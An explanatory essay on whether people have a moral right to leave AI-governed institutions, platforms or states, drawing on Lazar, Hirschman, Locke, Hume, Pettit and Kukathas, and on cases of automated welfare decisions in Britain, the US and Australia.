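# The right to leave an AI-governed system, and what people need to live outside it

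## What is an AI-governed system, and what counts as leaving it?

An AI-governed system is an institution, platform or state in which AI systems set, apply or enforce a substantial part of the rules people live under. Exit means withdrawing from such a system, whether by refusing a service, changing provider, moving away or founding an alternative. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about when people may leave a state or a religious community, and on what terms. The question arises again with AI because software now makes many decisions that officials and managers used to make, and may in time make most of them. Some people will find this unacceptable, even if most of their neighbours are content with it. Whether they have a right to leave, and what they would need to exercise it, depends a good deal on how we define governing and leaving.

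### Governing by rule and by design

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the constitutive norms of an institution or community. These are, roughly, the norms that fix people's roles in it and how those roles relate. The definition does not mention states or laws, so it also covers private organisations. A company governs in the full sense when it decides which posts are acceptable, builds that decision into its ranking software and suspends people who get round it.

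Software can enter at any of these stages, and a rule can change at one stage without changing at the others. In 2022 Australia passed a law requiring a human decision-maker to consider a welfare recipient's circumstances before altering a payment. The computer system kept following its code and automatically cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024, according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*.

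Law mostly governs by telling people what not to do and penalising those who do it. Pre-emptive governance means designing systems so that forbidden acts are impossible. For example, to prevent users from groping each other's avatars, the figures that represent them on screen, Meta's Horizon virtual world gives each avatar a boundary that others cannot cross. Lazar also uses the term for creating new permitted options and for "hypernudging", the legal scholar Karen Yeung's word for making some choices easy and others tiresome in a way that adjusts to each user's history. Unlike someone facing Meta's boundary, a nudged person can still disobey.

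Lazar imagines an extreme case, a city called Pre-Emptopolis, whose residents spend most of their time inside one unified set of online systems. They cannot assault one another, because the attempt fails to execute, and they cannot steal one another's virtual property. Language and image models screen every message and block those that break the designers' norms. The city needs neither law nor obedience, since a duty to obey presupposes that people could disobey. Theories of authority that address only when a state may coerce its citizens would therefore give no grounds for objection. Yet the designers have decided what everyone can do, and one can surely ask who authorized them to do so.

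Lazar doubts that anyone could build Pre-Emptopolis with existing technology or its likely extensions, but the example highlights an easily missed feature of ordinary law. Law works largely through voluntary compliance, so rulers have to publish it, and people can always break it. Lazar calls these accidental virtues because they give citizens something to criticise and a way to resist without anyone having planned them. Pre-emptive rules can work in secret, and the rulers decide how much resistance the system permits. The same reasoning seems to apply to leaving. A resident of Pre-Emptopolis could at least switch the machine off, but if a territory ran its doors, payments and vehicles on the same principle, its designers might have made leaving impossible.

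### Three settings

Automated decisions by governments are the best documented case. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must live in the United Kingdom to claim it. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office matched airline data against the list of claimants and flagged people who appeared to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025. It suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and wrote to the family asking for proof of residence.

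*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, records the outcome. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in this first rollout and confirmed 38% of the claimants as ineligible. Another 59%, or roughly 14,000, were eligible or dropped out of the exercise after a check of tax records. The airline data recorded intentions to travel rather than actual departures. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and over the land border also looked like emigrants.

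Much of the damage came from human choices about what should happen after a match. In the pilot, staff first checked payroll tax records for signs of a current job, which removed 12% of matches before anyone lost money. HMRC dropped that check in the rollout because it had to use temporary staff and thought the check was too complicated for them. People who had travelled to nearby European countries got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The scheme did find real overpayments, and HMRC puts the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

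This was data matching with staff behind it, and calling it AI would be a stretch, but it does show that an automated flag cost people money before anyone had heard their side. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has automated decisions more fully. Its system for survivors' benefits scans death certificates and application forms, applies fixed rules, and can grant a claim with no human involved. *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), from the department's internal watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General, estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 such decisions in one year had a legal or procedural flaw. But the evidence supported most of the grants, and many of the flaws were omissions from the written decision or notice. Errors that led to improper payments affected at least 2% of decisions and cost at least $2.7 million. Claims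 that the software cannot grant go to staff, which is a safeguard that matters for exit.

Australia's aged-care system lacks that safeguard. It sorts older people into funding levels using what the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes as a rules-based algorithm. Assessors conduct the interview but cannot replace the result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. At a Senate hearing covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a senator asked what the assessors were for, and the inquiry heard that they were there to run the algorithm. The health department defends standardisation as a way to share limited money consistently.

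The tool's error rate is unknown. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the Australian government, called the system's administration unreasonable in October 2026 but did not test the clinical results. In the review outcomes that Aged Care Guide lists, reviewers changed 132 decisions and upheld 92, but people mostly ask for a review when they have reason to think something went wrong.

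The second setting is AI platforms run by firms, which govern from inside the relationships between users. Lazar compares law to the banks of a river and platform power to the bonds between the water's molecules, because users can do to one another only what the platform makes possible. Facebook, now Meta, also keeps firm control of its rules. In 2020 it set up an Oversight Board to act as a kind of supreme court for its content decisions. Lazar thought the Board's rulings were often reasonable, but denied that it had authority to govern, because the company had created it unilaterally. Later events supported his view. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the speech rules without consulting or warning the Board, as the political scientist Allison Stanger recounts in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026).

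Lazar argues that AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also govern their users, because of how firms train them. One copy of a model writes pairs of answers, and another copy ranks each pair against a list of written principles. Developers turn the rankings into a reward signal for further training. Anthropic's first list for Claude mixed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with Apple's terms of service and set no priorities among the principles, so the model did much of the interpreting. When the model declines a request, the firm exercises power over the user. The model does too, but only in the sense that the developers did not substantially control that particular decision, which does not imply that the model is morally responsible.

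Government services and private AI platforms increasingly overlap. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes a British government tool that uses an OpenAI model to sort replies to public consultations. In the United States, Medicare has used an AI program to screen certain treatments in six states since January 2026, and it pays the contractors out of the savings from denials, according to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian. A person who cancels a subscription to an AI company may therefore still have to deal with its model when applying for government benefits.

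The third setting is a possible future order in which AI runs most of the economy and administration. It does not exist, so nobody can audit it, and claims about it have to rest on argument. Errors in Child Benefit are poor evidence about a far more capable system, which might make very few. People could still object to such a system's authority. Lazar adds in a note that if algorithms alone ran Pre-Emptopolis, with no living designers to hold to account, we would still have to ask whether they had the right to govern. Leaving would also require more. A claimant whose benefit stops can look for work, and a banned user can try a rival site, but someone leaving an order that ran the farms, banks and police would have to replace all of them at about the same time.

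### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual vocabulary for leaving comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can try to change it from inside by complaining, protesting or voting (voice). The people in charge learn from exit that something is wrong, and from voice they also learn what it is. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, holds people back from leaving. Exit and voice can interfere with each other. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people best able to say where it had failed. Hirschman at first thought that easier exit meant less voice, and he noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their critics to go into exile. He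 revised this view after the events of 1989 in East Germany, where the growing flight of citizens drove those who wanted to stay to protest. Later scholars turned the scheme into a formal game between a state and its citizens. All of this work assumes that people can at least complain or leave, and in a place like Pre-Emptopolis both would depend on the designers.

### Five degrees of exit

The smallest step is to refuse a single AI decision while staying in the system. An Australian pensioner who thinks the tool has put her in too low a funding class wants a person to decide instead. She would still depend on the same department, budget and law, and she would need a human with the power to decide. Her assessor currently has no such power, though the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, EconoTimes reports. If that route does not cover her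 case, refusing the result may mean going without the care. Legal rights to refuse automation vary by country.

Changing provider goes further, because the person stops dealing with the first provider altogether. Stanger points out that someone who switches to a competitor's AI assistant loses the months of conversations and corrections that made the first one useful, because these can't be transferred. The user is also now subject to the new firm's rules, which that firm can rewrite alone. Another option is to run a model at home. Nvidia and Microsoft have announced a chip that can run a 120-billion-parameter model, one approaching frontier capability, on a personal computer. But Stanger argues that the vendor still holds the power if it writes the software's permissions and can revise them. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, avoids part of that problem,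 though the user still needs the machine. None of these options helps with a system run by a state, since a benefit such as Child Benefit has no competing supplier.

People leave a state's automated decisions by moving to another jurisdiction. A family that emigrates from Britain escapes most of HMRC's reach but gives up Child Benefit, and probably also jobs, friends and a familiar language. Another country has to let the family in, and that country's offices may be just as automated. Emigrating doesn't get the family away from the platforms either because, as Lazar points out, algorithmic intermediaries connect people across national borders in a way that most laws do not.

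Some people would rather stay where they are and live as a partly separate community, and Stanger proposes a version of this for AI. Libraries, congregations, union locals or tribal nations would each host a small AI system, trained on the community's own records and answerable to a local board. In her example, a county historical society runs one on a three-year charter with a cap on its computing power, and it shuts down unless the board votes to renew it. Members would stop using the big firms' assistants for part of their lives, but they would still live under state law and draw on the public power supply. The founding group of 100 to 150 institutions would need $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. Stanger says the idea is already in practice in Taiwan, but in her main example from there, 447 citizens deliberated online about deepfake scams and influenced a national law. In Hirschman's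 terms this is voice rather than exit, so it is weak evidence that a community could run its own AI.

Founding a new polity is the most complete form of exit, and the clear examples predate AI. In precolonial Africa, people often responded to bad rule by moving onto open land, which became harder as the land filled up. Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, giving up a shared king and a joint foreign service. The split went fairly smoothly because Norway already had its own parliament and courts, but it still needed recognition and trade from Sweden and the other powers. A group that founded a state today to get away from AI rule would need both as well. If it wanted its own AI, it would also need compute (the hardware and processing time for training or running models), and it would probably have to buy the chips from the world it had left.

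## Do people have a moral right to leave?

A right to leave can mean several things. In the weakest sense it is a liberty, which means that someone who leaves does nothing wrong because they had no duty to stay. A liberty puts no duty on anyone else. If two strangers see a banknote on the pavement, each may pick it up, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. A claim against interference is stronger because it gives others a duty not to block the way, for example with border guards or by refusing to release a departing user's files. A claim to help is stronger still because it obliges somebody to provide money, information, transport or a place to go. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated liberties from claims in the 1910s. The distinction matters here because proving that leaving is permissible does not give a penniless person any way to leave.

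### Consent and the man on the ship

The oldest argument is that people who are free to leave but stay must obey. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution and refuses his friend Crito's offer to smuggle him out of Athens. He imagines the Laws of Athens reminding him that any citizen who disliked the city could have taken his property and left on reaching adulthood. Because Socrates was still there at seventy, they argue, he had agreed to obey the city or persuade it to change. By this argument, Athenians are free to leave, but only before a court sentences them.

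In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that political obligation comes only from personal consent. A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, explains the appeal of this view. Being born in a country is neither an act nor a decision, so it should not bind anyone to that country's government. No one may decide for other people what is in their interest, however good the intentions. Someone born into a perfect state would therefore remain free not to join it. By the same reasoning, an AI system that made excellent decisions would have no authority over people who had never agreed to it. They would have a liberty to leave and a claim against interference, since a government with no authority over someone has no obvious right to hold them. That claim would not entitle them to have their travel costs paid.

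Hardly anyone has expressly agreed to obey a government, so Locke relied on tacit consent. He thought people gave it by owning land, lodging in a house, travelling on a road, or even merely being in the territory. Simmons accepts that silence can sometimes express consent. Suppose a chairman ends a board meeting by announcing that the next one will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have all agreed to come on Tuesday. Their silence counts as consent because they know that the chairman wants their agreement, how to object, and when the time for objecting ends. Simmons adds that objecting must be reasonably easy and must not harm the objector too much. Silence would not express consent if the chairman asked objectors to cut off an arm, or if they could object only by resigning and giving up their company benefits.

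Living in a country does not meet most of these conditions for consent. No official asks residents at a set moment whether they object, and people who object by emigrating usually give up more than people who object by resigning from a board. Likewise, when a welfare office hands its decisions to an AI system, people who keep claiming benefits have not consented unless the office has told them they may refuse and has left them something to live on if they do.

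Simmons also objects that if residence counts as consent, then the residents of the worst tyranny have consented to it. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin concluded that obligation in Locke's theory really depends on the quality of the government, so people must obey one that stays within its proper limits, whether or not they have agreed to. If obligation did depend on that, anyone living under a sufficiently good AI-governed system would have to accept it. Simmons replies that consent can be necessary without being sufficient. A promise to help with a murder isn't binding, since murder is wrong. Someone who promises a friend half their income does owe the money, but they owe it because they promised, not because giving it is permissible. On this view, consent binds people only to a good government, but they have no obligation to even a good government unless they consent.

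Dissenters pose a further difficulty, because if a legitimate government needs the consent of all its citizens, one refusal would make it illegitimate for everybody. Locke and others sometimes let the majority's choice bind the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that only a person's own consent can bind them. Simmons suggests that a government could instead have authority only over the citizens who had agreed to it, a solution that, as far as he knows, none of them tried. On this view, a majority that voted to let AI run the courts would have authorised it only for themselves.

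David Hume made the best-known attack on tacit consent in 1748. He was criticising philosophers who held that everyone is born equal and owes no ruler allegiance without promising it. A Pomona College handout on his essay separates two of his arguments. The first is that people generally think they owe allegiance by birth, so we cannot infer that they chose it when they would deny doing so. The second is that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages does not freely choose to stay. Hume wrote that saying he does is like saying that a man carried onto a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, when he can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning.

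Hume's example shows that staying is weak evidence of consent when leaving would be ruinous. It does not show that the man has a right to leave, and Hume derived political duties from society's need for government, not from consent. But rulers who do appeal to consent can treat staying as agreement only if they let people leave and make leaving bearable, which may mean paying for it. This is a condition on their authority and does not entitle leavers to the money. It would no longer apply to a ruler who stopped appealing to consent.

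### Why the chance to leave does not settle who should govern

Lazar rejects a modern version of the argument in the *Crito*, that users who stay on an AI platform must accept its rules because it has competitors. He thinks that anyone who governs has to answer three questions: what ends they use their power for, how they exercise it, and who gave them the right to it. Good ends are not enough, because even users of a site that has been moderated wisely so far risk wrongful treatment in the future if no procedure constrains the firm that runs it. And if the firm's managers alone decide what counts as wise, users have no part in shaping the terms on which they deal with one another. In Lazar's view, only the community subject to the power can authorise it, through democratic procedures.

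The freedom to leave cannot replace such authorisation by itself. Most people would lose too much by giving up algorithmic platforms altogether, so the freedom that matters is the freedom to switch. That freedom helps to give a platform authority only if the alternative is reasonable, since a choice between two awful regimes authorises neither. To count as reasonable, Lazar argues, the alternative must itself have acceptable ends, fair procedures and a right to govern. We would need to know what those are before we could use exit to justify anything. Appealing to exit would also let the owners of a badly run platform defend their rule once a well-run rival exists, because they could point out that their users were free to go there, and keep those users without spending money on responsible government.

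Even a good alternative would leave two problems. First, one person's consent often changes nothing, because a firm may learn much the same about those who refuse if enough other people share their data. Someone who then accepts the terms shows only that they would rather have the small benefits than go without. Second, "take it or leave it" is hardly an offer between equals, since it lets users choose which firm governs them but gives them no say in its rules.

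None of this counts against leaving. Lazar's argument is about what a ruler may infer from people staying, and if that inference fails, people have less of an obligation than the ruler supposed. He would rather base authority partly on people's ability to resist. If they can protest or disobey without much burden and choose not to, he thinks they show some endorsement. But this seems open to the same doubts as treating residence as endorsement. People may keep quiet because they don't know how a system treats them or expect nobody to join them, and Simmons's conditions on silence would apply here too. Lazar claims only that the chance to resist can help confer authority, which is easier to defend.

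### Freedom from arbitrary power

Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary theorist of the republican tradition in political philosophy, defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another when they can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, whether or not they ever do so. The slave of a kind master is therefore unfree. Interference that follows a person's own declared interests is not domination. Pettit's example is a drinker who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. A friend who refuses to return it sooner is following the drinker's instructions.

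Pettit relies mainly on voice to keep rulers in line with what people want. In *Exit Left*, the political theorist Robert Taylor (2017) argues that exit can also do much of this. If the drinker could choose among many key-holders and drop any who proved unreliable, he would hardly need to explain himself, because his choices would show what he wanted. The threat of leaving also makes complaints more effective, since a wife who can afford to divorce an abusive husband can answer him back more safely. For this to work, leaving has to be legal and affordable, and the powerful person has to lose something when someone leaves.

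The republican argument supports a demanding claim against interference, because republicans object to people being able to leave only at their rulers' discretion. East Germany let some people go on those terms. Taylor reports that between 1963 and 1989 the West German government bought the freedom of about 33,000 East Germans, at 4,500 marks for a separated family member and 96,000 for a political prisoner. An AI-governed system that approved departures case by case would have the same fault, even if it approved nearly all of them. The argument also supports a claim to help, because a legal right to leave does little to protect someone who cannot pay for the move.

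Pettit himself doubts that exit can protect people from a state. He argues that if every citizen could leave a state's authority at will, its ability to make law reliably would depend on individual whim. Taylor answers that people move freely between American states, and between countries in Europe's Schengen area, without weakening the law in any of them. That is true, but those people move from one lawful authority to another. Pettit's worry seems stronger against people who want to stay where they are and be exempt from the state's authority.

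Taylor also concedes that the threat of emigration does little to discipline national governments because leaving is too difficult for most people, who must rely mainly on votes and constitutional limits at that level. Much of his evidence for the power of exit comes from local government, including American studies which found that locally funded school spending raised house prices and that competition between school districts raised test scores. These findings suggest that families shop around for schools. They are weaker evidence that officials abuse people less when residents can move, and Taylor grants that black and gay Americans won their freedom from local oppression mostly through laws, votes and court rulings.

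### Learning from people who live differently

The arguments so far concern the person who leaves, but John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) suggests one based on the benefit to everybody else. Mill defended "experiments of living" because he thought people are fallible and learn which ways of life are better only if somebody tries them. Robert Nozick later built a framework for utopia partly on this idea. If one AI-governed system organised schooling, medicine and work for everyone, people would struggle to notice its mistakes, because they would have nothing to compare it with. A community outside might discover whether children learn just as well without AI tutors.

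Lazar gives a related reason to doubt that any system could get the norms right once and for all. He thinks moral progress depends on people continuing to contest them, and that people who work on aligning language models are especially prone to the hallucination that we can settle the right norms, build a system to apply them and then forget about governing. Taylor argues more modestly that when American states have some discretion over how they run a welfare programme, other states can see what works and copy it.

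The comparison could easily mislead, though. People who leave are not a random sample of the population, and they may be poor, so if their community failed, we might learn only that it had too little money. Rulers could also run trials inside the system without letting anyone leave, but they would choose both what to try and how to judge it.

The argument that everyone learns from people who live differently supports leaving them alone. It also gives those who stay a reason to subsidise them, much as taxpayers fund research. But that is a public policy reason and gives leavers no claim of their own. The argument gives little support to someone who wants to join a way of life that others have already tried and understood.

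### What leavers may owe

People who leave take away at least their work and their taxes, and this may wrong the people who stay. In *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, Jeremy Waldron divides accounts of what we owe the state into two classes. In the first, we acquire obligations by consenting or by willingly accepting the benefits of other people's cooperation. In the second, we have natural duties regardless of what we have done. Either kind of obligation could give people a reason to stay.

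Under the principle of fair play, people who accept the benefits of a shared scheme acquire an obligation to carry their share of its burdens. Simmons mentions the familiar example of a baseball player who has never promised to accept the umpire's decisions, but would be wrong to enjoy the game and ignore them. He suspects that Locke had something like this in mind when he wrote about enjoying the roads. Similarly, a doctor who trains at public expense and emigrates the following week seems to have taken the benefit and left others to pay for it.

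However, a baseball player may go home after the game. Fair play requires people to contribute while they benefit, but it is hard to derive from this a duty to keep benefiting. At most, the doctor owes something for what she has already received. George Klosko (2003), in *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, quotes the philosopher Lawrence Becker's principle that we should return good in proportion to the good we receive, and a proportionate debt can be repaid. Calculating hers would mean subtracting what she had contributed and leaving out benefits she never chose, such as primary school. The remaining debt might justify making her repay it over time, but not preventing her from leaving. If AI did most of the work in a future order, people who left would also shift fewer burdens onto those who stayed.

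Christopher Wellman's *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law* defends state coercion without relying on what leavers have received. Wellman agrees that widespread political consent is a fiction, and he finds it surprisingly hard to say how citizenship differs from slavery, since both involve coercion without consent. He answers that states rescue people from a terrible danger. Without a state, decent people would fight over unclear rules about property, and more criminals would go unpunished. Victims would sometimes punish the wrong person, or punish too harshly, and start feuds. He concludes that states may coerce people who never agreed if they prevent all this, nothing else could, and they do it without imposing unreasonable burdens.

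Klosko describes two examples that Wellman uses elsewhere. In the first, Beth has a heart attack, and Alice takes Carolyn's unlocked car without permission to drive her to hospital. Carolyn normally has a right to her car, but Beth's danger outweighs it. In the second, a group of people need a bus to escape danger, and Alice, Beth and Carolyn each own part of one. A mechanic may take the parts and assemble the bus. Wellman sees obeying the law as each citizen's fair share of a joint rescue. Citizens cannot excuse themselves by giving up the benefits, because the rescue is for other people.

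This is a serious objection to opting out on the spot. Someone who stays in a town but ignores its courts exposes the neighbours to the disputes Wellman describes. The objection has less force against moving away, since the state can usually still protect those who remain. Klosko adds that we have to rescue others only when the burden on us is not too great. We must save a drowning child even if it ruins our shoes, but we need not run into a burning building, and states often demand a great deal, including military service. Wellman had anticipated this problem in a footnote, arguing that the benefits of citizenship far outweigh its burdens. Klosko points out that these benefits go to the citizens being coerced, and Wellman had rejected that kind of justification as paternalistic. People who find AI government intolerable would also consider staying a much greater burden than their neighbours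 would.

Rescuers may also have some choice about whom to rescue. *Political Obligations in a Sea of Tyranny and Crushing Poverty* agrees with critics who say that this kind of duty does not tie people closely to their own state, because needy outsiders have a claim on the same resources. If so, a leaver could perhaps do her share somewhere else. Wellman's argument also defends states in general, whatever technology they use. People who left an AI-governed state for a town with human judges and police would not be returning anyone to lawlessness. The argument would be strongest against leavers if a future AI system protected everyone from a grave danger and could do so only if everyone took part.

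Wellman and Simmons (2005) take opposite sides in *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* Simmons thinks that every attempt to establish a general duty to obey the law fails, and that no existing state is legitimate. Someone who agrees with him needs no special argument that people are morally free to leave, though particular promises or debts could still oblige some of them to stay.

### Leaving or voting

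Citizens who dislike how AI governs can also stay and try to change it, and many democratic theorists think this should come first. Lazar values collective self-determination, in which people jointly shape the terms they live on, and people who leave give up their part in that. He also warns that easy exit makes it harder to govern well, because government needs some central authority. Richard Dagger, a republican theorist whose views Taylor discusses, worries that mobile residents become customers who shop for cities as they shop for clothes. Well-educated people are the most likely to move, and failing places lose their civic leaders. Dagger would limit urban sprawl and make voting compulsory to build stable communities.

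Taylor accepts part of this. When only the better-off can leave, those who remain may become more vulnerable, as in Hirschman's example of the declining school. But he says only that there is reason to believe they become safer again once the poor can leave too, so he proposes helping more people leave. If he is wrong about how much help they need, a policy that provides too little could leave the poorest residents worse off than no policy.

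Voice and exit also give people different kinds of control. A voter has a tiny share in deciding everyone's rules, while a leaver decides alone whether to live under them but has no influence over what they are. Voice is therefore more useful to people who could accept an AI-governed system if it treated them better, and exit is more useful to people who object to any such system. These objectors might be a permanent minority and lose every fair vote. The majority could then run common services as it chose, but it is hard to see how winning a vote would entitle it to stop the minority from leaving. Voice might also fail everyone if rulers controlled the means of protest, as the designers of Pre-Emptopolis would. Pettit himself allows, in a passage Taylor quotes, that people who can end an arrangement at will have a sort of control over it.

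### Do those who stay owe leavers any help?

The libertarians Nozick and Chandran Kukathas would generally say that a right to leave does not oblige those who stay to help those who go. Taylor describes the exit rights in their theories as entirely formal. A formal right of exit means only that no rule or force stops a person from leaving. Kukathas cares much more about whether people are forced to belong than about how good their choices are. On this view, a leaver who cannot afford a home elsewhere is unlucky, but those who stay have not wronged her. They must let her take her own property but owe her nothing more, because taxing them to pay for her journey would make them serve a plan they do not share.

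But libertarian principles may require more than this. Locke allowed people to claim land only where they left "enough, and as good" for others, and Nozick kept a weaker version, under which taking something into private ownership must not make other people worse off. If the owners of AI systems also held all the usable land, water and energy, people who left would have nowhere to go, and even Nozick's principle might require some compensation. It could be small, though, because he compares people's situation with a world in which nobody had owned those things, and people there might have been very poor.

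Egalitarians think that leavers already own part of the common wealth. Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the earth was originally the common property of humanity and that landowners owed everyone compensation. He proposed paying each person £15 at the age of 21. Nobody alive can take full credit for roads, power grids and public research either, since earlier generations did much of the work. The same is arguably true of AI models that learned from the writing of millions of people. If people have a share in all this, it isn't obvious why they should lose it by leaving.

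Taylor argues for similar policies on the grounds of non-domination. He favours a basic income or grants of capital to citizens, along with vouchers for moving costs and deposits on new apartments. These would go mainly to people who now find it hardest to move. About half of American college graduates leave their birth state by age thirty, compared with 17% of high school dropouts. He suggests governments could fund much of this by redirecting existing spending on poverty.

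There is some evidence that such help benefits people. In the 1990s an American programme offered randomly selected public-housing residents in five cities a voucher and advice to help them move to a less poor neighbourhood. Five years later, Taylor reports, they had better mental health and less obesity than a control group, though the adults earned no more. But they had moved across town and still lived under the same laws and in the same economy. The experiment is therefore evidence that poor people benefit from help with moving, but weaker evidence that such help could sustain a life outside an AI-governed system.

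Taylor admits that officials who hand out help often need discretion, and that they can abuse it. Leavers would be especially exposed to such abuse, because they would depend for money on the system they were rejecting. Paying everyone a fixed sum, without requiring reasons, would reduce the danger.

Infrastructure is harder to divide than money. A leaver can't take her share of a power grid with her, and breaking up the grid might ruin it for those who stay. She could instead receive the value of her share in cash, or keep the right to buy electricity on the same terms as anyone else. Continued access might cost those who stay very little, and some libertarians might accept it where taxpayers had built the grid and it had no competitor. Cash is more controversial, since a large payment could tempt people to leave for the money, and those who stay have needs of their own. It would also be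 reasonable to deduct whatever the leaver owes under fair play, so some people might end up owing money.

It also matters who made leaving expensive. If the captain had Hume's passenger carried aboard, the captain has more reason to give him a boat than a stranger on another ship does. Similarly, a government that bought up the land on which people could have lived independently would bear more responsibility for the cost of leaving than one whose citizens were poor for other reasons. A libertarian could accept a claim against the first government if it had taken the land by force or fraud, while an egalitarian would want both governments to pay.

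## When is a right to leave more than a formality?

How much someone who leaves may claim from those who stay depends partly on whether she was already free to go without their help. Chandran Kukathas thinks she usually was. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as a group of islands, each a community with its own rules, in a sea of mutual toleration. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) explains that on this view individuals have only one fundamental right, the right to leave. Any other rights derive from it or are granted by the community.

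### Kukathas and Okin

For Kukathas, the right requires that the law not let a community stop people from leaving, and that they have somewhere else to go. He knows this offers little protection. The political theorist Anne Phillips (2007) notes in *Multiculturalism without Culture* that he would tolerate communities that leave children illiterate or force young people into unwanted marriages.

He also denies that people are unfree to leave just because they would lose a great deal by leaving. Suppose a chief executive wants to become a university professor, and someone offers him a billion dollars to stay where he is. Leaving would now cost him a billion dollars, but it would be odd to say that he is no longer free to leave. Phillips replies that the example works because the executive would be giving up money he does not yet have. It would be less convincing if leaving meant that he could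 no longer think of himself as a Catholic or a loving son. The executive will also be comfortable whatever he decides, whereas Hume's passenger would drown if he left the ship.

The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that a right to leave has to be realistic, or one that people can actually use. In many communities girls get less schooling than boys, marry young or with little choice, and grow up learning to defer to men. The women with the most reason to leave are therefore the least able to, and some cannot imagine leaving. In one of Okin's cases, the board of a fundamentalist Christian school ended a pregnant teacher's contract because it believed that women with young children should not go out to work. Okin calls this involuntary exit, and a right to leave did not help the teacher because she wanted to keep her job.

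Kukathas (2013) replied to Okin in *Exit, freedom and gender*. According to Martínez Vera (2013), in *Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple*, he argues that the worse someone's position is, the stronger her incentive to leave, and that the capacity to leave grows out of this incentive. He also argues that reform should come from inside the group and that state intervention should be a last resort because it may make matters worse. He had made a similar point about incentives in the earlier book, where he observed that Amish elders rarely defect and that refugee camps are not full of political elites.

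This is a fair warning against treating poor women as helpless. But having more reason to leave does not make someone more able to leave, since a prisoner in a locked cell has more reason to leave than one in an open prison. Refugee camps also contain only the people who got out, so we cannot learn from them how many others tried or wanted to. I find Kukathas more convincing when quoting an 1899 letter by the Javanese noblewoman Raden Adjeng Kartini. She wrote that she could break with the old traditions of her country, but not with her love for her parents. No government could remove that obstacle, and trying to remove it would hardly count as liberation.

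The two mainly disagree about how far a state may interfere to make leaving possible. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath, 2010) describes an extreme case in which officials removed 439 children and young women from a polygamous sect's ranch in Texas after allegations of rape and forced underage marriage. Some of the women objected. Milder measures, such as changing a community's schools or its inheritance rules, can also damage a way of life that other members value. Kukathas would rather accept some oppression inside groups than give the state that much power over them.

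Kukathas's worry carries much less weight when people want to leave an AI-governed state or a dominant platform. The organisation they are leaving is the powerful one, and making it hand over files or let people out threatens nobody's traditional way of life. Someone who shares his distrust of state power could consistently demand more from such a system than from an Amish village.

Even a realistic right to leave may not be enough. In *Rights of Exit* (1998), Leslie Green observes that churches, universities and families restrict their members in ways that would be unjust if a state did the same, and that members who complain may be told to love it or leave it. Green accepts Kukathas's point that people can freely take large risks, but asks whether leaving a social group is so much less risky than leaving a state that its members need no other rights. Few people think a government may censor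 newspapers as long as its borders are open. If a platform or an AI-governed town became as hard to leave as a country, its residents would seem to need the same protections inside it as citizens do.

### Which costs may a group impose?

The political philosopher Brian Barry accepted that leaving a group always has costs and asked which of them a liberal state may reduce. In Phillips's summary, Barry distinguishes three kinds. Intrinsic costs come with the loss of membership itself. An excommunicated Catholic may suffer terribly, but the Church must be free to decide which beliefs its members share. Associative costs arise when people use freedoms that no liberal state could take away, for example when parents stop speaking to a daughter who has married an outsider. External costs are all the others that a group imposes on someone who leaves, such as firing her from a job unrelated to religion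 or ruining her business with a boycott. The state may forbid these or make the group pay compensation.

In an essay reprinted in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike, 2003), Barry adds that a church may expel people who disobey, but neither it nor its members may inflict any other worldly penalty. He says people who leave should not suffer "gratuitous losses". He compares the position of some modern defenders of group rights with the Peace of Augsburg, the 1555 settlement that let German princes choose their subjects' religion. Subjects who objected had a right to emigrate, but only after paying their debts to the prince, which some could not afford to do.

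We can use Barry's division to judge whether a cost of leaving is fair, but not whether a person is able to leave. As Phillips objects, excommunication may make it unthinkable for a devout Catholic to defy the Church, and calling that cost legitimate does not make her any freer. Barry's categories are still useful for deciding who should change their behaviour. When someone leaves an AI platform, losing its advice is an intrinsic cost, and friends who won't install another app impose an associative one. A firm that deletes the leaver's files or reports her to lenders as unreliable imposes an external cost.

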